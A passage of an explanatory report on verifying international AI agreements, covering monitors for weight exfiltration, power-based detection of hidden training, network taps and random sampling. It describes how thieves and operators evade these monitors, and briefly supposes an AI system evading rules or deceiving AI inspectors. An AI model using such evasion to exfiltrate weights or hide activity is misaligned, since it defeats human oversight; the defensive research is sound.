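Rinberg and colleagues classify individual tokens as safe, suspicious or dangerous, but leave the operator to decide how to combine these results over time. Someone stealing weights slowly might never produce a single token that looks alarming. Counting answers with a mismatch wouldn't help much either, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model, in Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*.

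They therefore look at the size of each mismatch and add up the evidence across answers. Suppose large mismatches occur in no more than a fraction q of honest answers. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a large mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a large mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and an answer without one halves it. On an honest server the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. A thief who causes more mismatches pushes it up.

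The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "large", and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. This guarantee holds only while the users' prompts, the model and the server resemble those in the honest test runs. An operator who changed the software would have to recalibrate the monitor.

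Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models, using 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 answers for each combination of model and attack. When the thief didn't know the seed, the monitor detected every attack, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. It did much worse against a thief who knew the seed and could hide data only where two tokens were nearly tied. With two of the models, it caught every attack at the highest leak rate but missed most or all at the lowest. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none, even at the highest rate of 0.03 bits per token.

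They also tried a simple alarm based on the classification by Rinberg and colleagues. It missed every attack by the thief without the seed and raised a false alarm on every honest sequence. But they had to choose their own rule for combining tokens, so this result doesn't disprove the 200-day estimate. Keri Warr of Anthropic is a co-author of all three papers on recomputation, and nobody outside this group of collaborators appears to have repeated the results.

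At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a 1,000-gigabyte model would take more than 260 trillion tokens, but stealing a 256-bit secret key would take only about 8,500. Judging by the average answer length in the experiment, a thief could send the key in about 30 answers. The monitor still hadn't raised an alarm by the 250th answer.

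## Can inspectors tell what AI chips are being used for?

Inspectors can usually tell when a chip is training a model, because training changes the chip's power use in ways that running a finished model doesn't. In two studies from 2026, software classified 97% to 98% of short recordings correctly. It did much worse against some disguises it hadn't been trained on. In a large data centre, even a 3% error rate would produce more false alarms than inspectors could handle. The results also hold only if nobody has falsified the readings, which is hard to guarantee when the suspect owns the chips.

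### The physical trace of training

During inference, when a model answers users, the chip performs only forward passes, which send text through the model's layers to get an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, and an update, which applies those changes.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Training on a text therefore takes about three times as much energy as only processing it. Energy use alone can't identify training, though, because a chip could use the same energy by processing three times as much text. A chip's balance between calculation and memory traffic isn't enough either, because 35% of 286 ways of running a model without training it had a balance within the range for training.

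Changes in a chip's current over time are more informative. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the weight update made training especially recognisable. The chip probably spends most of the update moving data instead of calculating, so its current briefly drops.

Power use in large training clusters also has a slower rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how thousands of chips calculate together, then pause about once a second to exchange results. Power falls by around 30% during each pause. A system that answers users lacks this regular rhythm because it keeps adding new requests and dropping finished ones.

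Workload classification looks for these patterns. The software takes a short stretch of readings x, called a window, and gives it a score s(x) for how much it resembles training. It raises an alarm if

s(x) > τ

As in image matching, changing the threshold τ trades misses against false alarms. But here the software has no listed item to compare with. It has to generalise from examples, so its accuracy depends on which examples it was trained on.

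### Learning from examples of training

Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop card to data-centre processors. Of these, 867 were training runs, and about half of those were disguised as something else.

The classifier was 98.2% accurate overall. It flagged 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. It was tested only on runs it had not learned from, but it could have learned from other runs of the same program or disguise.

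To see how it handled unfamiliar disguises, they sorted the disguises into 20 families and withheld one family at a time from its examples. For the 18 families designed without knowledge of the classifier, it detected an average of 95.2%, although the worst result was 59%. The other two families came from a simulated opponent who had studied the previous version of the classifier. It detected 87% of one and only 43% of the other, which brought the average for all 20 down to 92.2%. (Gargiulo and Kulp cite 98.2% as the average across disguises, but that is the overall accuracy.)

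When the classifier was trained only on honest work, it missed one disguise completely and caught just 6% of another. After training on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time and usually got better at recognising others too. Image platforms don't seem to have this advantage, since Jain and colleagues found that listing one altered picture often didn't help catch the next.

Training on several chips was also harder to hide than training on one. Rahman and Tajdari tried four families of disguise on servers with up to eight chips, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of each, even when it hadn't been trained on that family. Chips that train together must exchange data, which gives an operator another pattern to conceal. This result is encouraging because an agreement would mostly concern runs on thousands of chips, but nobody has repeated the test at that scale.

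Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and sampled the current about 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of honest work, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. When they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy fell only to about 95%.

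They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the hardest one between 48% and 88% of the time (a 95% statistical interval). Adding a rule that checks directly for the dip in current during an update raised the detection rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%.

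The improved figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule for a disguise they had already seen fail, so the figure doesn't show how the system would do against the next one. They set the rule to cause no false alarms on their own honest recordings, but it caused some on recordings they hadn't used to set it.

### What a disguise costs

An operator has to pay for a disguise in training speed. Gargiulo and Kulp measured this on four models and found that their disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. For the disguise that was hardest to detect, the loss was between 34% and 69%. At a loss of 69.3%, a run that would normally take 100 days takes

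100 / (1 − 0.693) ≈ 326 days

At the smallest loss, 28.1%, it takes about 139 days.

Altering an image takes almost no effort, and anyone can then copy the altered version. Disguising a training run takes extra work at every step, so the total grows with the size of the run. Monitoring could therefore slow down a developer that cheats, even if it never detects the cheating. A longer run also gives the verifier more chances to notice it.

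This advantage has limits. A developer needs to succeed only once, because it can copy the finished model as easily as a picture. A government that badly wanted a particular model might accept three times the cost.

Disguising training can make it less efficient without slowing the chips. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre's power use and tested eight disguises against a detector that follows the rhythm of training as it drifts. Only one disguise hid training from the detector in more than a quarter of five-minute windows. It didn't slow the chips, but it made each calculation less useful for learning. When they trained a small language model with this disguise, they needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same quality, depending on the version of the disguise. Better settings reduced the 93% to 81%. The model had only 30 million weights, and they don't know whether the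 increase would be similar for a leading model.

These figures measure the overhead of particular disguises, and someone may find a disguise with less. Jain and colleagues proved a minimum size for any successful alteration against some image hashes, but no comparable minimum is known for disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the energy needed for the backward pass is a physical limit that no disguise can remove. This limits how much training an operator can do with a given amount of energy, but it doesn't prove that the training must look different from permitted work.

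### Comparing a chip with its declared work

These classifiers look for forbidden work. Inspectors could instead check each chip against a list of declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors record a chip's power use while checking that it is running approved code. They could then use the recording as a reference.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether supply current can be used to verify a GPU's declared work, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The software was trained only on recordings of this work and scored each new window of the recording by how unusual it looked. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of windows from a separate recording of declared work exceeded it. An alarm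 required three of five consecutive windows to exceed the threshold.

The method flagged at least 99.9% of windows with hidden training, including training under five disguises it had never seen. Kimpson also hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared work. The monitor detected all of them, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

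However, the chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours and was writing answers for only about 29 minutes. There were no false alarms in those 29 minutes, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of up to about six an hour. The test also left out the disguise that had given the earlier classifiers the most trouble, and Kimpson didn't adapt the disguises to this monitor.

If inspectors compare chip activity with a reference built from declared work, they don't have to predict how an operator might cheat, but the reference must be complete and honest. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the monitor flagged every window of prompt reading, a failure that an inspector would at least notice.

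The monitor also failed in a more dangerous way, by raising no alarms. In one test, the software had learned only what writing answers looked like, but the recording used to set the threshold also contained idle time. Idling was unfamiliar, so it got high scores, which raised the threshold so far that training fell below it, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. The same thing can happen if an operator trains while the inspectors are recording. When the threshold was set so that only the highest 5% of scores in the recording exceeded it, training during about 5% of the recording was enough to hide one of the disguised runs.

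A monitor that never raises an alarm may therefore be broken. Inspectors can check by running some training themselves and seeing whether the monitor flags it. The broken monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so this check would have exposed it. But in the test with a corrupted recording, the monitor still flagged nearly all ordinary training while it failed to flag the disguised run. So inspectors would need test cases as hard to detect as the cheating they worry about.

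The reference also has to cover normal variation. In a rougher test, a reference made from a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A service that runs many models under changing loads would need far more recordings than Kimpson's single small model did, and nobody has measured how quickly the work of making them would grow.

An inspector can't simply rely on a classifier trained elsewhere. Kimpson tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on the new recordings. One detected all three runs of a disguise that neither had been trained on, but it also flagged every window of permitted prompt reading. The other flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading, but missed one of the three disguised runs completely. Differences in the measuring equipment may partly explain these results, but an inspector with only one version could not have predicted which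 kind of error to expect.

### False alarms in a large data centre

An invented example shows how a small error rate per window becomes a large number of alarms, much as it does per comparison in image matching. It applies Rahman and Tajdari's error rates to a million windows, of which 100 contain hidden training:

real alarms = 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 30,600

Only about one alarm in 310 would be real. A data centre with 100,000 chips would produce a million 30-second windows every five minutes.

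Inspectors could raise the threshold, but they would then miss more training. They could also wait for several suspicious windows in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of flagging three permitted windows in a row would be 0.0306³, or about 3 in 100,000.

But successive windows from a chip are not independent, because a chip often runs the same program for hours. If a permitted program resembles training in one window, it will probably resemble training in the next. In the extreme case, 3% of permitted programs always trigger the alarm and the rest never do, so waiting for three windows would remove almost none of the false alarms. Apple's requirement of 30 matches had the same weakness when a user had many near-identical photographs.

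Kimpson and colleagues simulated whole days of disguised training and found that misses are not independent either. Their most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. If each of the 288 windows in a day had an independent 27% chance of detection, the detector would flag about 78 of them, compared with about three at an honest data centre, and every run would stand out. Instead, 13% of the runs escaped. Runs with certain rhythms were detected in only 1% to 7% of their windows, and some would probably have escaped this test however long it continued.

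To combine the windows, they kept a running score like the one that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used to detect stolen weights. Each window has a value p, roughly the share of honest windows that look at least as suspicious. The score starts at 1, and each window multiplies it by

e = 1 / (2√p)

A window more suspicious than 99% of honest ones has a p of 0.01 and multiplies the score by 5. The least suspicious window possible halves the score. The system raises an alarm when the score passes 1,000, so five windows in a row with a p of 0.01 would trigger one.

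If honest windows are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is below 0.1%. The simulation came close to this, with three false alarms in 2,000 honest days. A real data centre might produce more false alarms, because something harmless could look suspicious for weeks.

Some permitted work does have a steady rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues mention repetitive scientific calculations and large batches of model tests. They also found a regular pulse from one chip's power controls. Watching rhythmic work for longer makes a false alarm more likely. Inspectors could keep a list of harmless rhythms to ignore, but an operator who knew the list could hide prohibited work by matching one of those rhythms.

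Kimpson's monitor detected undeclared computing, but its score couldn't show whether the work was AI training. The monitor was in alarm more than 99% of the time during undeclared computing that had nothing to do with AI. Those alarms were correct because the work was undeclared. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which is a reason to investigate but not proof of a violation.

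### Whose reading is it?

Whether a verifier can trust a chip's built-in readings depends on who controls the machines. A cloud company monitoring a customer runs the machines itself, so it can rely on its own measurements. Under an AI agreement, the suspect may own the data centre and control all the software that reports the measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such an operator could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Improving the classifier would not help, because the false readings could be identical to those from permitted work.

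Rahman and Tajdari assume this can't happen. They say their results depend on chips whose readings nobody can alter, a signed connection to the verifier, and protection for the monitoring program. They leave building these to hardware researchers.

Secure hardware can sign such evidence. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a current server produces two signed reports, one covering the software loaded on the main processor and the other covering the AI chip. A remote party can check both, and the AI chip releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the check succeeds.

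Unlike a judgement based on power use, these reports can show that a machine loaded one exact program. But Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, stress that a report identifies the software without showing that it behaves properly. Inspectors would still have to examine the program to decide whether it could be used for forbidden training.

The verifier also has to trust the chipmaker, which may be difficult if the company is based in a rival country. And the reports are secure only if whoever has the machine doesn't attack it physically. Asad and colleagues state this assumption, and *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for signing claims about large AI models, also excludes physical attacks. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), researchers have published a cheap physical attack that defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers.

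Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. The paper instead proposes certificates to prove that a machine belongs to an organisation trusted to guard it. Such a certificate could reassure a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, but it wouldn't help a treaty inspector who suspected the organisation guarding the machine.

A sensor owned by the verifier doesn't rely on the operator's software or the chipmaker's keys, and it can reveal activity that the chip's readings leave out. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power at the wall during 49 of their workloads. Some disguises made the rest of the computer work much harder, which was visible at the wall but not in the AI chip's readings.

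The verifier has to get the sensor into the building and stop anyone from tampering with it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably require continuous monitoring on site. A meter for the whole data centre would be less intrusive than a probe on every chip, and it could be simple. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, two readings a second were enough if each averaged the power over half a second or less. With a suitable meter, they detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

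That result still needs a test in a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulated training on published measurements, but designed the simulated inference themselves and haven't compared it with real recordings. Some operators may also smooth their power use to protect the electricity grid, which would weaken the rhythm at the meter. The verifier might then have to measure closer to the chips.

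| Source of evidence | What it can show | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in readings | Power, temperature, memory use and similar measurements | The operator's software, or protections that don't yet exist |
| Signed hardware reports | Which program the machine loaded | The chipmaker and anyone with physical access |
| The verifier's own sensor | Current or power | That nobody has tampered with the sensor or its connection |

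In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed all three approaches, as well as devices that monitor network traffic. They concluded that states could probably get around the technical checks until researchers made substantial progress. The 2026 studies have made external sensors more promising, but they haven't yet shown that one would work against a determined state.

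### How much hidden computing a meter can rule out

Some agreements might limit the amount of computing instead of the kind. Every calculation uses energy, so inspectors could try to check such a limit by measuring power draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that even a power meter nobody can falsify puts surprisingly weak limits on the amount of computing.

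The energy that a machine uses over a day, say, is

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, and r₁ and r₂ are the average energy per operation of each kind. E₀ is the energy used for everything else, such as idling and cooling. The meter measures only the total, E.

The energy an NVIDIA A100 used per operation varied about 25-fold, mainly with the format in which the chip stored its numbers. Even within one common format, it varied twofold, largely depending on the values of the numbers. If the declared work could legitimately use anything from 110 to 219 units of energy, the verifier would have to accept any reading up to 219. An operator whose declared work needed only 110 could then use the other 109 for hidden work.

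Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter might fail to rule out, even if the verifier knew that the declared work had run in its declared format. The worst case was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in that format, which is possible because hidden work might use a faster one. This figure may overstate the danger, since it assumes that several conditions favour the cheat at once. In a test, they hid work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity without exceeding the energy limit.

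The verifier could narrow the range of possible hidden computing by rerunning the declared work on its own chips and measuring the energy used. That would reduce the worst case to about 34% of capacity, or about 6% with further assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip. But a chip's energy use also depends on its clock speed, which the operator controls and the meter can't measure. Without a trustworthy clock reading, rerunning the work would hardly help, and the verifier still couldn't use the meter to rule out about one whole machine's worth of hidden computing.

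## What can treaty inspectors do that image scanners cannot?

Treaty inspectors could enter data centres, demand records in advance and check the same few parties year after year. An image platform has hardly any of these powers. These powers should let inspectors catch a government that routinely breaks the rules on computers it has declared. They would help much less against hidden computers, and inspectors would still have to decide whether each irregularity was cheating or a fault.

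### A few known parties

A platform checks pictures from millions of people and sees only what they choose to upload. Anyone could have avoided Apple's scanner by switching off iCloud Photos. The parties to an AI agreement would be a few governments and the companies in their jurisdictions, and they couldn't opt out as quietly. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, and that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal can count as a sign of a more serious violation.

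Physical access can also make up for missing technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) say that inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave the building.

Inspectors could also restrict how chips are connected. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry answers to users, but not the huge volume of weight updates that chips exchange when thousands of them train together. This would make forbidden training inefficient even if nobody was watching, whereas image platforms can only look for forbidden pictures. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at spreading training across distant sites, which could weaken the restriction.

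Repeated checks matter because a single failure can expose a whole programme of cheating. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft that its designer posted online for criticism, uses this idea to plan a monitoring system for rival states. It assumes a covert adversary, which won't cheat if

P × C > G

where P is the chance of detection, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the expected gain. If getting caught would cost a government four times what it hoped to gain, a detection chance above 25% should be enough to deter it.

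The condition fails if a government stands to gain enough from a violation. It might expect a secret AI project to make it so powerful that nobody could punish it afterwards. C would then be close to zero, and even certain detection wouldn't deter the government. Punishment also has to come before the government benefits from the violation. One commenter on the draft adds that deterrence might not work on an AI system that was itself trying to get around the rules, because it may not care what happens after someone catches it.

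### What a hostile government can do

People who evade image scanners mostly have ordinary computers and little help, but a government could build a copy of the monitored data centre, including the monitoring equipment, and practise until an attack worked reliably. The draft's designer accepts this, but argues that the attack would still have to beat every layer of defence at once, each time. And if the inspectors choose records at random, the government can't learn from practice which ones they will pick.

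Inspectors also have to show that they haven't missed anything. A platform only has to judge the pictures it receives, not prove that its users have no others. But a limit on training would fail if one country trained a large model in a data centre the inspectors didn't know about.

Each side would also fear that the other was using inspections to spy. According to War on the Rocks, negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive verification. An AI data centre may contain model weights, customers' data and military work, so governments could be just as reluctant to let inspectors in. An article in Lawfare suggests that cryptography could solve this problem by letting one country run agreed checks on its private data and prove the result to the other without revealing the data.

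The two sides would also need computers to run the checks, and no advanced chip exists that both would trust. According to the draft, researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that nuclear rivals could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

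### Taps, hashes and random challenges

The designer's solution is for each side to use its own computers and compare the results. The system would work in five steps:

1. Inspectors install a *network tap*, a device that copies traffic, on the cables that carry data into and out of a group of servers. A simple glass splitter makes the copy, and either side can examine the splitter under a microscope.
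2. The tap computes cryptographic hashes of the traffic and sends them to both sides. The prover computes the same hashes from its own copy, to make sure that the tap isn't sending out anything else.
3. The prover stores the traffic itself, with a list of what each part contains, such as a user's request or a downloaded file.
4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to produce the matching records and load them into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre.
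5. The prover, the verifier and a third party each have their own computer there. Each computer checks the records against the hashes, reruns the work and looks for forbidden activity. They release a verdict only if all three agree.

When developers make commitments on their own, they can hash a false record as easily as a true one. The tap solves this by hashing the traffic that actually crossed the cable. The prover also commits to everything before it learns which records the verifier will check, so it can't prepare only those.

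The verifier might need fast AI chips to rerun the work, and the only ones available might come from a factory it doesn't trust. In that case, a small, simple device the verifier trusts would give the chip the inputs but not the prover's declared answer. A sabotaged chip would then have to do the calculation, because it couldn't just repeat that answer.

The rerun must also give exactly the same result, despite the rounding differences that can make honest reruns diverge. The designer argues that this is possible if the prover records the type of chip, the weights, the software version, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes constantly while the model answers users. In a proof of concept, the designer has reproduced the calculations of Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights.

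One commenter objected that exact reruns would force developers to freeze or rebuild all their software. The designer replied that most systems for answering users already give repeatable results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for answering users but not for training, where each step depends on the previous ones. The high cost of Gensyn's exactly repeatable training run is some evidence for the commenter's view of training.

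So far, the design avoids the weaknesses of image hashes because everything has to match exactly. But an exact record of a conversation doesn't show whether the conversation broke the rules. The designer expects AI inspector agents to judge that, and they could miss a disguised violation or flag harmless work, as image scanners do. The verifier does have one advantage over a platform, which is that it can recheck old records with better software. An offender can delete a picture before a platform's next scan, but a prover that deleted a record would fail the challenge, so a cheat has to get past programs that haven't been written yet.

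### How many records to check

If a fraction p of the records are false and the verifier checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of records are false, the chance that 3,000 random checks find at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. As in an opinion poll, the total number of records hardly matters, so a verifier needs about as many checks for a billion records as for a million.

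| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false | If 0.001% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 3% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% | 10% |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every false record they check. If they recognised only half of them, 3,000 checks would have about a 78% chance of finding at least one if 0.1% of records were false.

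Rare violations are much harder to find. The draft describes 200,000 chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day. Suppose a government used 10,000 of those answers to plan cyberattacks. A verifier making 3,000 perfect checks would have a 0.2% chance of finding one that day. If it did this every day for a year, the chance would rise to about 47%. Sampling is therefore better suited to rules that a cheat has to break on a large scale.

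Random sampling could also make zero-knowledge proofs practical. These would remove the need for the sealed computers, because the verifier's devices would never handle the prover's data. The draft cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed a text of 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 sampled answers a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's answers were false.

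Leading models are much larger, so each proof would take longer. zkLLM also works with whole numbers, so its results can differ slightly from those of ordinary AI chips. Nobody has yet combined such proofs with exact reruns.

### What the taps never see

Sampling cannot find activity that left no record. A government that declared 90,000 chips and hid another 10,000 could pass every challenge. When a commenter raised this problem, the draft's designer agreed that it was very important but treated it as outside the design. The designer said the solutions were more political than technical.

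Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to detect, and several small ones could train a model together. But few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could watch the supply chain. They would first have to locate existing chips, relying on what governments declared and what inspectors could confirm.

Servers in a monitored data centre could also do secret work without sending anything through a tap. Inspectors could look for this by comparing the declared work with the chips' capacity, though they would need a good estimate of how heavily the chips were used.

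Inspectors could also erase anything hidden on the servers by filling each machine's memory with random data. They would then ask for random pieces of that data. A machine that had kept a secret model wouldn't have room for all the random data, so it couldn't return every piece they asked for. For a group of servers, this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in drives.

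A cheat might store the random data on another machine and fetch it when asked. Fetching it would take one or two microseconds, compared with about a tenth of a microsecond from the machine's own memory. The verifier could in principle notice the delay, but according to the draft, nobody has shown that such a timing test can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

A government might also bypass the taps with radio signals or tiny changes in the power supply. The designer thinks shielding and jamming could keep these channels below a few thousand bits a second, but couldn't eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, smuggling out a 1,000-gigabyte model would take about 250 years, while a 1,000-character message would take eight seconds. Inspectors could therefore stop a government from moving a large model this way, but not from sending the model a question and receiving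 a short answer.

### A fault or a violation?

When the taps work, some failed checks are easier to interpret than others. A prover that can't produce the right record for a hash fails the challenge outright. But if a rerun gives a different result, the prover may have lied, a stray particle may have flipped a bit, or the software may have mishandled an unusual case. If the sealed computers disagree with one another, one of them may be faulty or sabotaged.

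Apple's reviewers could have cleared most wrongly flagged users by looking at the pictures. Treaty inspectors may not have evidence that is so easy to check. They would then have to ask for more records, and each request would make the prover more suspicious of spying. A false accusation against a government could end the agreement, whereas a scanning system keeps running even if a false accusation ruins a user's life. But governments have more ways to defend themselves than users do, since they can bring their own experts and ask for another rerun.

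Dismissing doubtful alarms is risky too. In a hypothetical case where honest equipment fails one check in 1,000, an honest prover will fail about three of 3,000 checks. If another 0.1% of records are false, about six checks will fail. But an honest prover would also fail six or more about 8% of the time, so one round of checks couldn't show whether records were false. After 100 rounds, an honest prover would have about 300 failures and a dishonest one about 600, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

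Repeated checks therefore help here too, if the verifier knows how often equipment fails when nobody is cheating. A government that planned to cheat could use unreliable equipment during the trial period so that six failures would look normal later. One commenter expects cheats to hide among the inspector agents' false alarms until the verifier learns to ignore the alarms. The commenter argues that no procedure for investigating alarms can fix this, because the detector's error rate limits what any investigation can establish.

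The verifier could also fake a fault to send itself one bit of secret information. Its sealed computer would deliberately give a wrong answer, so the three computers would disagree and produce no verdict. The designer therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate and on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that always end in a finding of either a fault or bad faith. The draft doesn't specify these investigations, and its designer asks readers for ideas.

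Some incidents would leave no time to investigate. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warn that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network. The affected government could have only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked it.

### Combining six kinds of evidence

Governments could use other checks besides taps. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own.

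| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what the chip runs | Someone may have tampered with the chip or its design |
| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs trusted computers for the analysis |
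| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Look for secret projects from outside | Other countries may be unable to confirm the findings |

The last three don't depend on the declared computers, so they could reveal a data centre that the taps don't cover. A secret project on thousands of chips would probably need many people, and any of them might talk. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also lists whistleblower protection as a way to verify AI activity, and stresses that developers' own reports can't replace outside oversight.

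If six independent layers each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 95% of the time. But false alarms add up in the same way. If each layer wrongly raised an alarm in 2% of years, an honest government would face at least one false alarm in about 11% of years. Apple planned to report a user only if every check agreed, which makes false alarms rarer but missed violations more common.

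Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which may be too optimistic for some pairs. A government that chose only loyal staff and kept them isolated would weaken both the interviews and the whistleblower programme. A hidden data centre would escape all three technical layers.

### Four judgements of feasibility

The main studies agree more than their wording suggests. The most optimistic, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that countries could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. They could verify some with existing hardware, but others would need large investments first.

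In the MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart also think many agreements could probably be verified, even if the world needed this very soon. They say the vast majority of the methods they discuss would need years of research before use, but they assume governments would be willing to accept intrusive inspections in place of the missing technology.

Baker and colleagues doubt that the technical layers could yet stop a determined state, but they found a plausible way to deal with every practical problem they identified. They think the layers that rely on people are closer to ready.

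The most recent and most cautious study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), brought together Chinese and Western researchers. It divides the options into oversight, proof and infrastructure, says that the mechanisms "vary in maturity", and calls for more research and testing before the two countries choose among them.

The disagreement is largely about how much access governments would allow. Inspectors could start with simple methods if governments let them count chips, guard buildings and question staff. Otherwise, verification would have to wait for technology that protects governments' secrets. The test-ban negotiations suggest that governments might well refuse access, although a frightening AI incident might change their minds.

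The history of image hashing is a reason to be careful about calling monitoring designs "plausible". Nobody rigorously and independently tested PhotoDNA's advertised error rate for over a decade, and outside researchers then found serious weaknesses. Most of the monitoring designs are even less tested, because nobody has built them yet.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true of small computations, but the published proofs for training and for answering users are still far too slow to cover everything a leading company does. The article suggests that the idea of technical proof has support in China as well as in the West.

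### Trials so far

Researchers have tested several parts of such a system separately. The engineering company Amodo Design is studying whether glass splitters can tap the fastest cables in AI data centres without disrupting them. The result will determine whether inspectors can cheaply monitor both incoming and outgoing traffic and the traffic between chips, which they would need to monitor to check training. Amodo's experiments on wiping memory are at an early stage.

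Some of the equipment already exists for other purposes. The German stock exchange company Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp trading traffic in Frankfurt. Arms-control researchers have built CIVET, which measures radiation from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes. These examples show the basic functions are practical. But Deutsche Börse wasn't trying to deceive its own devices, and CIVET's test is much simpler than determining whether an AI model has broken a rule.

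In a demonstration described in the draft, Hausenloy and Li also used Anthropic's Claude as an inspector. They gave it readings of a chip's power, memory use and temperature, and it judged whether the chip was training a model. The draft lists resistance to deliberate deception as an open problem for all AI inspectors.

Adversarial tests have so far targeted individual methods, such as training records, model fingerprints and power monitoring, and nobody appears to have run one on a complete system. The draft's designer hopes to find more flaws on paper before building anything for an attack team to test in a laboratory. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes with companies and government institutes, followed by organised attempts to defeat them.

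There is some demand for this work within the industry. IFP, a US think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* presents verification as the way to do so without naive trust between the two countries, though Amodo has an obvious interest in the idea.

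### What the two governments have agreed

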